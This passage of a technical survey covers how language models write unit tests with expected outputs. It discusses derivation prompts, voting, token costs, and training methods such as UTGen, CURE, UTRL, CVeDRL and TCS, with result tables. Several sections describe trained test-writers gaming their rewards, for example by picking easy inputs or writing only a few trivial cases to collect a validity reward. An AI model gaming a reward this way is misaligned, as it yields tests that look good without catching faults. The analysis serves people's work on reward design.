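|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tests at once | 74.02% | 84.63% | 38.97% | 57.95% |
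| TestChain without Python | | | | 61.54% |
| TestChain | 80.85% | 90.24% | 48.72% | 71.79% |

Writing the outputs separately raised GPT-4's accuracy on the hard problems by 3.6 points. That is seven more correct tests out of 195, a difference small enough to be chance. The full system added another 20 correct tests, but it introduced written thoughts and Python together, so their separate effects are unknown.

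Li and Yuan don't report results for a Calculator that writes its reasoning but can't run code. If it scored close to 72%, reasoning would account for most of the gain, and if it scored close to 62%, running Python would account for most of it. Li and Yuan credit the interpreter, which is plausible for problems with heavy arithmetic.

The inputs may have differed too. GPT-4's tests ran 88.5% of the lines in the reference solutions when it wrote whole tests, 83.7% in the version without Python, and 90.6% in the full system. Part of the small gain from writing outputs separately could therefore come from easier inputs.

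### When the model can see the program

Predicting what a given program will return is simpler than writing a test, because the model only has to carry out the calculation, without interpreting a problem statement. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) measured this ability with *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The best result was 81%, from GPT-4 when prompted to reason in writing. They found that such prompts could improve performance but left the models far from solving the benchmark.

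The original examples no longer distinguish strong models from one another. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that models get close to the maximum score on them but do much worse when the programs stay the same and the inputs change, so it uses 7,450 examples with altered inputs. The drop suggests that familiarity with the originals accounts for some of the high scores.

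*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* uses longer programs and has the clearest comparison of the same models with and without reasoning. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to LiveCodeBench's hard problems. Each case has one input that takes the program few steps and another that takes it more. The models had no tools, and the prompt asked only for the exact output in a fixed format. The table shows the share of correct answers:

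| Model | Short input, reasoning off | Short input, reasoning on | Long input, reasoning off | Long input, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 93.0% | 32.9% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 91.5% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.2% | 82.0% | 13.0% | 44.2% |

The model, program and input stay the same within each comparison, so the gap comes from the reasoning setting. The gap may still overstate what a single derivation adds, because a model with reasoning on can check its answer and start again, and the experiment did not limit all models to the same amount of computation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap may instead understate the effect, because "off" meant the provider's minimal setting, which may have allowed a little reasoning.

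The models also had to give the values of several variables partway through a loop on the long input. GPT-5.6 Sol got these right 65.5% of the time with reasoning and 7.8% without. The other two models almost never got them right without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could still give the final output for about a third of the long inputs without reasoning, so it may have guessed some of those outputs or found them by a shortcut. But the two tasks differ in other ways, such as how many values the model has to give.

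The four models that ran with reasoning on were still 16 to 38 points less accurate on long inputs than on short ones. In one program, the short input took five passes through a loop and the long one took 1,002. In the Python cases, switching to the long input turned 339 right answers into wrong ones and 26 wrong answers into right ones. Long inputs can also lead to larger numbers or different branches of the program, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop.

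This supports one piece of advice in Wang and colleagues' prompt, to start with an input the model can handle reliably. A test writer can often avoid a thousand passes through a loop by choosing a smaller input. Even then, some programs are too hard for current models. On 30 cases that used a library routine for optimising networks, models answered 6 of 120 questions correctly in the best of seven settings and none in the other six.

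### When the model sees only the problem

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced test output prediction, a task closer to test writing. The model receives a problem statement and an input and has to state the correct output. It has to understand the problem, but it can't choose an easier input.

*DuET* used 442 of these questions to compare several ways of working out the output. In one, the model wrote pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and then simulated it in text. In another, it wrote real code and simulated that without running it. The baseline used neither. Each method's final answer was the most common of ten samples. GPT-4 Turbo was right 74.2% of the time with the baseline, 74.1% with pseudocode and 72.2% with code.

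They repeated the pseudocode comparison with four models on 76 of the more recent questions:

| Model | Baseline | Simulating pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Mistral Large | 59.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0% | 34.4% |

Writing out a plan and following it therefore brought no consistent gain and made Mistral Large much worse. *DuET* defines the baseline by its lack of code or pseudocode, so the baseline models could still reason in ordinary prose. This means the results don't show how this kind of working compares with no working at all.

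How the model works out the output can matter a good deal. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote very brief pseudocode, it was right 25.1% of the time after a step-by-step simulation and 35.0% after a condensed simulation in three steps. With more detailed pseudocode, the two kinds of simulation were within two percentage points of each other. The larger gap with brief pseudocode may be because it doesn't contain enough detail to follow step by step.

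*DuET* also split GPT-4 Turbo's results by whether the programs it wrote for the same problem were correct. Simulating pseudocode gave the right output 86.7% of the time when the programs were correct and 53.9% when they were incorrect. The 13.3% error rate with correct programs suggests that the model often makes calculation mistakes even when it knows a correct method. The higher error rate with incorrect programs probably reflects misunderstood problems as well as harder calculations.

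### An instruction to derive is not enough

Wang and colleagues measured how well untrained models wrote whole tests under their derivation prompt. They also measured how often the same models wrote a correct program in one attempt:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, tests | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, programs | Qwen3-4B, tests | Qwen3-4B, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 72.8% | 76.3% | 76.5% | 88.4% |
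| CodeContests | 43.8% | 25.6% | 43.6% | 53.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% | 33.5% | 50.9% | 74.5% |
| LiveBench | 27.8% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 72.5% |
| CodeForces | 20.7% | 7.3% | 54.1% | 28.8% |

The 14B model was told to work out the output and to change the input if in doubt, but it still got about two in three tests wrong on LiveCodeBench and four in five on CodeForces. Formatting errors explain little of this, since they affected only 1% of its tests. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting every badly formatted test as correct would raise accuracy on LiveCodeBench only from 28.6% to about 38%.

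Wang and colleagues did not test the same models without the derivation prompt, so their results don't show how much it helped. They can be compared only roughly with results from other studies. With the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right on 20.6% of LiveCodeBench tests and 12.9% of CodeContests tests. Liang and colleagues had a lightly fine-tuned version of that model write the outputs directly, and it was right 28% to 44% of the time. However, they used different problems and left out most illegal inputs, which would raise the score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that derivation lowers accuracy, but it also gives no sign of a large benefit for this model.

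Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the 14B model but reasons at length before it answers. It beat the larger model on four of the five benchmarks, by more than 33 points on CodeForces, and roughly matched it on the fifth, CodeContests. This suggests that skill at reasoning matters more than being told to reason, although the two models differ in other ways.

The table also shows that getting one output right was usually no easier for Qwen3-4B than writing a correct program. On four benchmarks the model wrote correct programs more often than correct tests, and on LiveBench almost twice as often. Some of its tests may have failed because the input was illegal or the problem had several right answers, so bad derivations may not explain the whole gap.

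CodeForces is the exception for Qwen3-4B, but the scores there may favour the tests. Another model wrote the reference solutions, with at most three attempts at each problem, so the hardest problems may have counted towards the program score but not the test score.

Larger models also made many mistakes when a prompt asked them to work out the output first. Prasad and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a faulty program for each of 170 MBPP problems and asked for a test that would expose the fault. GPT-4o's expected outputs were right 60.4% of the time and DeepSeek-V3's 58.0%. When the prompt left out the program and asked for any valid test, the figures were 57.3% for GPT-4o and 63.5% for DeepSeek-V3. The faulty program may therefore have misled the models, but it can't be the only cause of their mistakes.

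### Voting over several derivations

One derivation may contain a mistake that others avoid, so Prasad and colleagues take the most common output from eight derivations and keep the input only if at least four agree on it.

How well this works depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose each derivation is right 40% of the time, independently of the others. If the wrong answers are all different, only the right answer can collect four votes. It does so for 41% of inputs, so the system discards the other 59%, and every test it keeps is correct. On a yes/no problem, all the wrong answers are the same. The system then keeps every input, and if it settles ties at random, only 29% of the tests are correct, compared with 40% from a single derivation.

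In *DuET*, taking the most common of ten answers instead of a single one raised GPT-4 Turbo's output accuracy from 65.8% to 74.2% on the 442 LiveCodeBench questions. The inputs were fixed, so the gain didn't come from discarding difficult ones.

Prasad and colleagues measured how much voting helped with debugging. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to repair 325 faulty MBPP programs over three rounds, using three generated tests in each. Some tests came from UTGen, a version of the model that they had trained to expose faults. Others came from the untrained model, which wrote tests from the problem description without seeing the faulty program. The figures are the shares of programs that were correct after the repairs:

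| Source of tests | With voting | Without voting | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTGen | 37.54% | 26.15% | 11.4 |
| Untrained model | 34.77% | 30.77% | 4.0 |

Without voting, UTGen's tests were less useful than the untrained model's. With no tests, the model repaired 23.08% of the programs using only its own criticism, and UTGen's tests improved on that only slightly. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to UTGen's inputs, which expose faults more often but have outputs that are harder to work out. Voting therefore matters most for tests that are likely to expose a fault.

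The model reasoned before stating the output both with and without the vote, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of derivation. It doesn't isolate the effect of the vote either, because a single derivation leaves no agreement to check, and removing the vote therefore also removed the rule for discarding doubtful inputs. The 11.4-point loss is in successful repairs, and the change in output accuracy could be larger or smaller.

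### The cost in tokens

Wang and colleagues report how many tokens Qwen3-4B used on average to derive and write one test:

| Benchmark | Tokens per test |
|---|---|
| MBPP | 2,419 |
| LiveCodeBench | 4,326 |
| LiveBench | 4,711 |
| CodeContests | 6,086 |
| CodeForces | 7,309 |

At 16 tests per problem, as in their experiments, this comes to about 117,000 tokens for one CodeForces problem. Voting multiplies the number of tokens again. To collect three tests, Prasad and colleagues' procedure may try up to nine inputs with eight derivations each, for a maximum of 72 derivations.

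The token counts look more reasonable when compared with those for writing programs. Xu and colleagues found that one generated test took 22% to 34% as many tokens as one candidate program, using models that reasoned at length for both tasks. A system that samples many programs can therefore add one derived test for each program by using about a quarter to a third more tokens.

For best-of-N selection, many inaccurate tests may work as well as a few accurate ones and use fewer tokens. Suppose directly written tests are right 20% of the time and derived ones 50%, and that faulty programs pass both kinds at the rates Wang and colleagues measured. Choosing between one correct and one faulty program with ten derived tests gives the correct one 94% of the time, compared with about 96% for 200 direct tests. The derived tests use about 73,000 tokens at the CodeForces rate, while the direct ones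 use 6,000 at 30 tokens each.

That calculation assumes the tests are independent, which is doubtful for 200 tests from one model. It also depends on the direct tests staying above the break-even accuracy of 12.5%. The advantage also disappears if a program must pass every test to earn a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Models that reason by default

Many current models reason before they answer without being told to. The prompt in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* had no instruction to show working, yet the models with reasoning turned on were right on 82% to 93% of short inputs. For such models, an instruction to work step by step probably adds little, and the reasoning setting matters much more.

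People often turn reasoning off to save time or money. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.5-9B got 50% to 59% of outputs right with its thinking mode off. A prompt that let the model write out its working might have helped, but they did not try one.

Telling a model to switch to a smaller input when unsure could still be useful with reasoning on. Strong reasoning models made far more mistakes on long inputs than on short ones, and a model that has to expose a fault may well pick a long or extreme input. The advice could prevent some of those errors, but the resulting tests might catch fewer faults.

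No published study appears to have given a reasoning model the same test-writing task with and without these instructions. Even with the instructions and its own long reasoning, Qwen3-4B got about half of its LiveCodeBench tests wrong.

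## Can a model be trained to write tests that are both correct and demanding?

A model can be trained to write tests that are both correct and demanding, although training usually improves correctness more than difficulty. Tests get better at separating correct programs from faulty ones mainly when training rewards the model for writing tests that faulty programs fail. If training rewards only correct expected outputs, the model can do well by choosing easy inputs.

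### Easy inputs

A prompt that tells a model to start with an input it can reliably handle, as Wang and colleagues' prompt does, may lead the model to pick inputs that are too easy to expose a fault. The faulty program that adds the three smallest elements passes their trained model's test [2, 3, 4, 1] → 6. It also passes the model's other published test for the array exercise, [4, 1, 5, 2, 6] → 7, since 1 + 2 + 4 is 7.

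Two examples prove little, because short inputs often miss this fault by chance. In a randomly ordered list of n different numbers, the chance that the first element is not among the three smallest, so that the faulty program goes wrong, is 1 − 3/n:

| Length of list | Cuts to compare | Chance of catching the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | 6 | 40% |
| 10 | 36 | 70% |
| 50 | 1,176 | 94% |

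Longer lists expose the fault more often but take far more work. A test writer who suspects the fault can avoid the extra work by putting the largest number first. The test [5, 1, 2, 3] → 8 exposes the fault with only three cuts to compare. A short input can therefore be demanding, but choosing one requires the model to reason about how a program might go wrong.

### Asking for a test that breaks a program

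Prasad and colleagues measured what happens when a model aims at a particular fault. They used their harder collection of 170 faulty MBPP programs. The model either wrote any valid test from the problem description alone or also saw the faulty program and had to write a test that would break it. The table includes results for the same request after training with their method, UTGen:

| Model and request | Inputs that exposed the fault | Correct outputs | Both |
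|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, break the program, after training | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, any valid test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, break the program, after training | 56.1% | 59.2% | 34.7% |

Before training, the 7B model found more inputs that exposed the fault when it tried to break the program, but its accuracy fell so much that the share of useful tests hardly changed. Two Llama models showed the same pattern. The 32B model lost no accuracy on these problems, but on the larger set of 325 faulty programs its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 35.6%.

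Prasad and colleagues attribute the conflict to edge cases being harder, but their figures only partly support this. Dividing the last column by the first gives the accuracy on inputs that exposed the fault, and a similar calculation gives the accuracy on the rest. When the 7B model could write any valid test, it gave the right output for 52% of the exposing inputs and 59% of the others. When it tried to break the program, those figures were 37% and 43%.

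Accuracy therefore fell by about 15 points both on inputs that exposed the fault and on inputs that didn't. Had accuracy on each kind stayed the same, the larger share of inputs that exposed the fault would have lowered overall accuracy by only about one point. Part of the drop may have come from including the faulty program in the prompt, since faulty code misled models in experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Konstantinou and colleagues. The model may also have chosen more awkward inputs, even when they didn't expose the fault. The experiment changed both the request and the contents of the prompt, so it doesn't show how much each explanation contributed.

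Showing the model a faulty program can also make its tests less useful. In a third set of problems, people had introduced the faults, and the programs failed every test, so almost any input exposed the fault. The 7B model wrote a useful test 86.5% of the time from the description alone, but only 53.9% of the time when it saw the program and tried to break it.

### Training on deliberately broken programs

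UTGen builds training examples from coding problems that come with a correct solution:

1. The model rewrites the solution with a realistic mistake, of the kind a programming student might make.
2. It proposes inputs, and the researchers keep those for which the broken program and the reference solution give different outputs.
3. The output of the reference solution becomes the expected output.
4. The model sees this output and writes reasoning that leads to it. In the training example, the reasoning comes before the output.

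Each example is demanding because its input exposes a fault, and its output is correct because it comes from running code. The method produced about 30,000 examples for each of the smaller models and nearly 70,000 for the 32B model.

The untrained model's prompt already asks for reasoning before the output, so UTGen's gains come from the training rather than from adding a derivation. The 7B model's output accuracy rose by 17 points, and the share of its inputs that exposed the fault also rose slightly, so it did not become more accurate by producing more inputs that miss the fault.

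But about two thirds of the additional correct outputs were for inputs that the faulty program already handled correctly. On inputs that exposed the fault, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. After training, one in five of the 7B model's tests was useful, as were 34.7% of the 32B model's. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both reached 33.3% without this training.

The tests also helped with repairs. Using UTGen's tests and voting over derivations, the 7B model fixed 29.4% of the 170 programs. It fixed 24.1% when the untrained model wrote tests aimed at the fault, and 17.1% when the untrained model wrote tests from the description alone. In best-of-10 selection on an extended version of HumanEval, accuracy was 88.0% with UTGen's tests, 85.7% with the untrained model's tests aimed at the fault, and 85.4% with its tests written from the description alone.

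### Rewarding a test for the faults it catches

Reinforcement learning can use the mistakes a model really makes instead of mistakes it adds on purpose. In CURE, the method of Wang and colleagues, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all the labelled tests in the dataset. The reward for a generated test depends on how the programs do on it:

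- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of faulty programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of faulty programs that pass it.

Dividing this by the number of faulty programs gives an estimate of μ, a correct program's average lead over a faulty one per test. A correct test adds the share of faulty programs that fail it, which estimates 1 − p_01. An incorrect test subtracts the share of faulty programs that pass it, which estimates p_00.

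Suppose the programs for the array exercise are the correct one, the one that adds the first three elements, and the one that adds the three smallest. The last column shows a simpler reward, which is 1 if the correct program passes and 0 otherwise:

| Test | Faulty programs that pass | CURE's reward | Reward for accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 1, 2] → 8 | none | +2 | 1 |
| [2, 3, 4, 1] → 6 | three smallest | +1 | 1 |
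| [1, 2, 3, 12] → 6 | both | 0 | 1 |
| [5, 1, 2, 3] → 7 | none | 0 | 0 |
| [5, 1, 2, 3] → 6 | three smallest | −1 | 0 |

CURE gives the same reward to a correct test that every program passes and a wrong test that every program fails, since neither helps choose between programs. Under a simpler reward that treats all correct tests alike, a model can score higher by choosing inputs whose outputs are easy to work out, and it isn't penalized if those tests let faulty programs through.

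Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 100 steps with each reward. The error rates used earlier come from these runs. With the simpler reward, p_01 was 42.2% and p_00 was 14.7%, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's. If 80% of the outputs were right in both cases, μ would be 0.43 with the simpler reward and 0.49 with CURE's, so by the Hoeffding bound the simpler reward would require about 28% more tests for the same guarantee. The difference is real but moderate, and the correct tests from the model trained with the simpler reward still caught most faulty programs.

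When the labelled tests are too easy, CURE can penalise a correct test that would catch a bug they miss. Suppose the only labelled tests for the array exercise are [1, 2, 3, 12] → 6 and [2, 3, 4, 1] → 6. A program that adds the three smallest elements passes both and counts as correct. If the model then writes the correct test [5, 1, 2, 3] → 8, that program fails it, so CURE treats the test as wrong. The program that adds the first three elements returns 8 and passes, so the reward is −1. The wrong test [5, 1, 2, 3] → 7 would score 0, because both programs fail it.

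The full training run lasted 350 steps on about 4,500 of the easier CodeContests problems. These are the 14B model's results before and after it. The last column is the difference between best-of-16 selection and a single attempt:

| Benchmark | Output accuracy | Single attempt | Best of 16 | Gain from selection, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces | 20.7% → 82.3% | 7.3% → 12.1% | 12.5% → 25.9% | 5.2 → 13.8 |
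| CodeContests | 43.8% → 86.0% | 25.6% → 32.1% | 33.4% → 44.4% | 7.8 → 12.3 |
| MBPP | 72.8% → 91.6% | 76.3% → 78.5% | 83.2% → 88.2% | 6.9 → 9.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% → 81.4% | 33.5% → 40.5% | 45.1% → 50.5% | 11.6 → 10.0 |
| LiveBench | 27.8% → 73.3% | 36.4% → 47.5% | 51.7% → 60.2% | 15.3 → 12.7 |

Training the model only to write programs did not make its tests more accurate. Fine-tuning only on tests that earned positive rewards worked less well than reinforcement learning, which can also learn from bad tests.

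### Did the inputs get easier?

After training, the 14B model wrote a correct program in 12% of its CodeForces attempts but stated the right output in 82% of its tests. It may have learned to choose small inputs and work through every possibility, as a good test writer would, and may also have learned to choose inputs so simple that most faulty programs handle them correctly. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of faulty programs the tests caught before training, so we can't directly tell how much each change contributed.

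The gain from selection is an indirect check. It rose sharply on CodeForces and CodeContests, so the tests there clearly became more useful. On LiveCodeBench and LiveBench it fell slightly, although output accuracy more than doubled. Easier inputs could explain the drop, but the trained model's programs were also better before selection, which left less to gain. It's also possible that 16 tests at the old accuracy were already enough for most problems, or that the drop was partly due to chance.

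The smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, gives more cause for suspicion. Training raised its output accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 50.9% to 86.8%, but its gain from selection rose only from 5.5 to 5.7 points. On the other four benchmarks, that gain changed by less than two points.

The reward for this model may have encouraged easy inputs, because it favored short answers and an input with a short derivation is often easy. Wang and colleagues had adjusted the reward to shorten the model's answers, so that among tests with above-average scores, only the length of the answer mattered. Among these tests, one that caught ten faulty programs could receive a lower reward than one that caught five if its derivation was longer.

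Even so, the training improved the 4B model's tests. They were better than the untrained model's tests for choosing among programs written by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-4o-mini's programs, best-of-16 accuracy was an average of 5.5 points higher with the trained model's tests than with GPT-4o-mini's own.

Fixing the inputs in advance is the cleanest way to rule out easier inputs as the explanation for a gain in accuracy. Xu and colleagues did this with LiveCodeBench's output prediction task, and models trained with their method predicted the outputs more accurately. At least for that method, part of the gain comes from working out answers better.

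### Training a tester against a programmer

A fixed set of faulty programs becomes less useful once the tester can catch them all. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, address this by training two copies of Qwen3-4B in turns, one to write tests and the other to write programs. They call the method UTRL. In each answer, the tester writes a whole set of test cases, with reasoning before each one. Two rewards make up its score:

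- For discrimination, the researchers discard the cases that the reference solution fails. The reward is the share of eight sampled programs that fail at least one of the remaining cases.
- For validity, the reward is the number of cases that the reference solution passes, divided by the total number of cases or by 12, whichever is larger.

The tester needs both the validity reward and the discrimination reward. Without the validity reward, more than half of its cases were invalid, because invalid cases don't lower the discrimination reward. With both rewards, fewer than 35% were invalid. Without the minimum of 12 cases, a single trivial case would earn the full validity reward, and the tester did end up writing only a few trivial cases, even though it could still earn the discrimination reward.

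The programmer then trains on the valid cases, and its mistakes become harder to find. The discrimination reward had dropped from 0.63 to 0.37 at the start of the second round, and further training raised it to 0.45. The second round also improved best-of-32 selection for all four models whose programs Lee and colleagues tried, by about one point on average.

These are the shares of TACO problems solved when different tests chose among 32 programs:

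| Source of tests | Programs by Qwen3-8B | Programs by Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the dataset's tests | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, UTRL | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| The dataset's own tests | 21.0% | 24.4% |

UTRL's tests did better than GPT-4.1's, but they achieved only about half the improvement over a random pick that the dataset's own tests did.

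Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on the dataset's tests without reasoning, and another on tests and reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the invalid cases removed. The tests from the model trained with reasoning scored programs more like the dataset's tests did, with a rank correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.52. But they were worse at choosing the best program, and they lacked highly discriminating cases.

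The filter may be partly responsible. If Gemini more often got the output wrong on hard inputs, removing its mistakes would also have removed many of the hardest tests. The comparison can't isolate the value of reasoning, because the two training sets contained different tests.

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with UTRL on 4,500 CodeContests problems, to match the model that Wang and colleagues had trained with CURE. When Qwen3-8B wrote the programs, selecting among them with UTRL's tests gave a correct program for 14.1% of the TACO problems, compared with 9.7% for CURE's tests. When Qwen3-14B wrote them, the figures were 15.9% and 12.7%. Adversarial training may be only part of the reason for UTRL's higher scores. UTRL also had reference solutions to check each test, and its tester plans a varied set of cases in one answer. CURE's tester writes each test separately, so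 some of its 16 tests may be nearly the same.

### Rewarding coverage instead

CVeDRL, a training method from Shi and colleagues, uses no faulty programs. The model is given a problem with a correct solution and writes a test file for that solution. The file loses points if it crashes or contains a wrong expected output. If it passes, its reward depends on branch coverage, which is the share of the branches at the program's decision points that the tests run.

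A plain coverage reward led the model to write tests for ordinary inputs and neglect edge cases. Shi and colleagues therefore made the reward rise exponentially:

reward = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

Here c is the coverage and α controls how steep the curve is. When α is large, most of the reward comes from the last few branches. For complicated programs, the rewards for passing tests are also larger and the penalties for wrong outputs are smaller, so that the model has less reason to avoid difficult code.

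On an extended version of MBPP, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the basic reward wrote tests that passed 69.5% of the time and covered 89.8% of branches. The exponential curve mainly raised coverage, to 96.8%, while the adjustment for complexity mainly raised the pass rate, to 80.0%. With both, the pass rate was 83.7% and coverage was 97.4%.

On the extended HumanEval, training raised the small model's share of passing test files from 34.5% to 85.9%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-4o. But the trained model wrote only 2.4 assertions per file, while GPT-4o wrote 5.4. If each assertion is right or wrong independently, about 94% of the trained model's assertions were right, compared with 96% of GPT-4o's. By the same estimate, 78% were right before training, so training made the model's assertions much more accurate, but probably not more accurate than GPT-4o's.

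Full coverage doesn't guarantee that a test catches faults, as the input [1, 2, 3, 12] showed. Using the tests to choose between programs adds another risk, because the model then sees a candidate that may be faulty. In training, it saw only correct programs and was rewarded when they passed its tests, so the reward doesn't discourage it from copying what a program does. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and suggest using deliberately altered programs in future work.

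CVeDRL's tests still worked well for selecting programs. With Llama3-8B's programs on the extended HumanEval, they gave an accuracy of 72.14%, compared with 72.13% for CodeRM-8B, the test writer of Ma and colleagues. The reference solution passed only 32.8% of CodeRM-8B's test files. CVeDRL needed fewer tests than CodeRM-8B. It came close to its best result with about ten tests and was far ahead of CodeRM-8B with five, but the two were about equal with a hundred.

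### Correctness first, counterexamples second

Xu and colleagues train a model to write correct tests first, then tests that are both correct and demanding. In their method, Test Cases Scaling (TCS), the same model learns to write programs and tests. Whenever it is asked for a test, it is given one of its own recent programs. In the first stage, the model gets a reward of 1 if the test's expected output matches the reference solution's output and the test isn't a copy of a sample test. In the second stage, the model is given only programs that have failed one of the dataset's tests, and it gets a reward of 1 only if its test is correct and makes the program fail.

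The order matters because a weak model almost never earns the second reward. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success and provide no training signal for GRPO. When Xu and colleagues used the second reward from the start, it stayed close to zero for many steps, so they switched to it only when about 75% of the tests were correct. This took 200 steps for the 1.5B model and 40 for the 7B model.

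After training, using its own tests to choose among its programs raised the 7B model's accuracy on TACO from 24.1% to 35.4%, a gain of 11.3 points compared with 4.3 before training. On LiveCodeBench the gain shrank from 14.5 points to 11.8, even though both the programs and the final choices improved. CURE's 14B model showed the same contrast between harder competition problems and LiveCodeBench.

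To find out which part of the training mattered, Xu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on each task separately. These are the results on TACO:

| Training | Single attempt | Chosen by own tests | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.63% | 5.78% | 0.15 |
| Programs only | 11.16% | 11.92% | 0.76 |
| Tests only | 7.85% | 15.35% | 7.50 |
| Programs and tests | 12.31% | 20.52% | 8.21 |

Learning to write programs did little for the model's tests. Learning to write tests made them useful and also improved its programs slightly.

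Xu and colleagues also compared a 7B model trained with only the first reward, for correctness, with one trained in both stages using the same amount of computation. On TACO, they discarded programs that failed a single known test, then used each model's own tests to choose from the rest. The tests raised accuracy from 35.8% to 36.7% for the model trained only for correctness, and from 36.3% to 39.4% for the model trained in both stages. This is the most direct evidence that correct tests become more useful when training also rewards catching faults.

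None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning is correct. In one published example, the task is to decide which of two players wins a card game. A player may take a card from the table only if it is lower than the one just played. The model let the second player take a 2 after playing a 1, then left that card out of his hand, so he appeared to have none left. The two mistakes cancelled out, so the expected winner was right. The test even eliminated two faulty programs that had passed all the public tests. But in a game with only two possible winners, a reward based on the final answer will often reinforce bad reasoning.

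### What each method needs

All five methods need some outside evidence of what is correct, though only during training:

| Method | Evidence of correctness | Source of faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| UTGen | Reference solution | Solutions the model has broken on purpose |
| CURE | Labelled tests | The model's own attempts |
| UTRL | Reference solution | Attempts by a second model |
| CVeDRL | Reference solution | None |
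| TCS | Reference solution and labelled tests | The model's own attempts |

A reference solution can check a test on any legal input, including inputs that the dataset's tests don't cover. CURE uses labelled tests, which can only check programs, so it has to infer whether a new test is correct from how those programs behave. But it can use problems that have tests and no published solution. Wang and colleagues suggest training without any labelled data as a next step. The model would then have to judge its tests by its own programs, and it could be rewarded for a mistake that appears in both.

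## When should the expected output come from running code instead?

The expected output should come from running code whenever a program for the problem is more reliable than the model's written working. The model then writes only the inputs, or a short script that generates them, and the program produces the outputs. When nobody has a trusted program, researchers use a slow but simple one or take a vote among several. Both methods avoid arithmetic slips, but the outputs can still be wrong if the problem was misread.

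TestChain relies partly on running code, since its Calculator writes a few lines of Python for each input. The methods below run a complete program on every input, so extra outputs take almost no extra work and the inputs can be far too large to work through by hand.

### Running a reference solution

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, collected about 47,100 competition problems and produced tests for 26,600 of them, a dataset they call HardTests. GPT-4o saw each problem together with a correct program and wrote:

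- ten small inputs
- a function that generates random inputs, or one function for each possible answer if the answers fall into categories such as yes and no
- functions that generate inputs meant to break faulty or slow programs
- a validator that rejects illegal inputs
- a function that judges answers, for the quarter of problems where comparing text isn't enough

They then ran up to eight human-written solutions on the inputs. If two solutions gave the same output on more than 90% of the inputs, those shared outputs became the expected outputs. The model calls cost an average of $0.23 per problem.

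He and colleagues treat a set of tests as a classifier that accepts a program if it passes every test. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are really correct, so it falls when faulty programs get through. Recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, so it falls when wrong expected outputs reject good programs. The true verdicts came from official tests or from the competition site. This table gives precision, then recall, in percent:

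| Programs written by | TACO's tests | CodeContests' tests | HardTests, ten small inputs only | HardTests, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0 / 79.0 | 51.6 / 86.0 | 42.4 / 92.3 | 79.2 / 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.2 / 78.9 | 61.8 / 89.6 | 53.1 / 97.2 | 81.5 / 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 / 75.4 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 80.9 / 97.7 | 93.2 / 96.5 |
| People | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 62.7 / 94.2 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

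HardTests averaged 11.2 points more precision and 11.0 points more recall than the two older collections across all four sources of programs. Its precision was lower in only one comparison, with TACO's tests on programs written by people.

The column for small inputs shows that correct outputs aren't enough. Those tests also took their outputs from human solutions and rejected few correct programs, but their precision was 12 to 37 points below that of the full set. One reason is that about 30% of the faulty programs written by models failed because they ran out of time, which a small input can't reveal. Tests with written derivations have the same weakness, since a model can only work through small inputs.

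TACO's low recall has causes other than wrong outputs. In one problem, a program must divide two numbers to within a small tolerance. TACO compares answers as text, so it rejects a correct program that prints more decimal places.

To see whether better tests make better training rewards, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems that appear in both HardTests and TACO. The reward was all-or-nothing. They evaluated the results on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

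| Tests used in training | Solved in a single attempt | Solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
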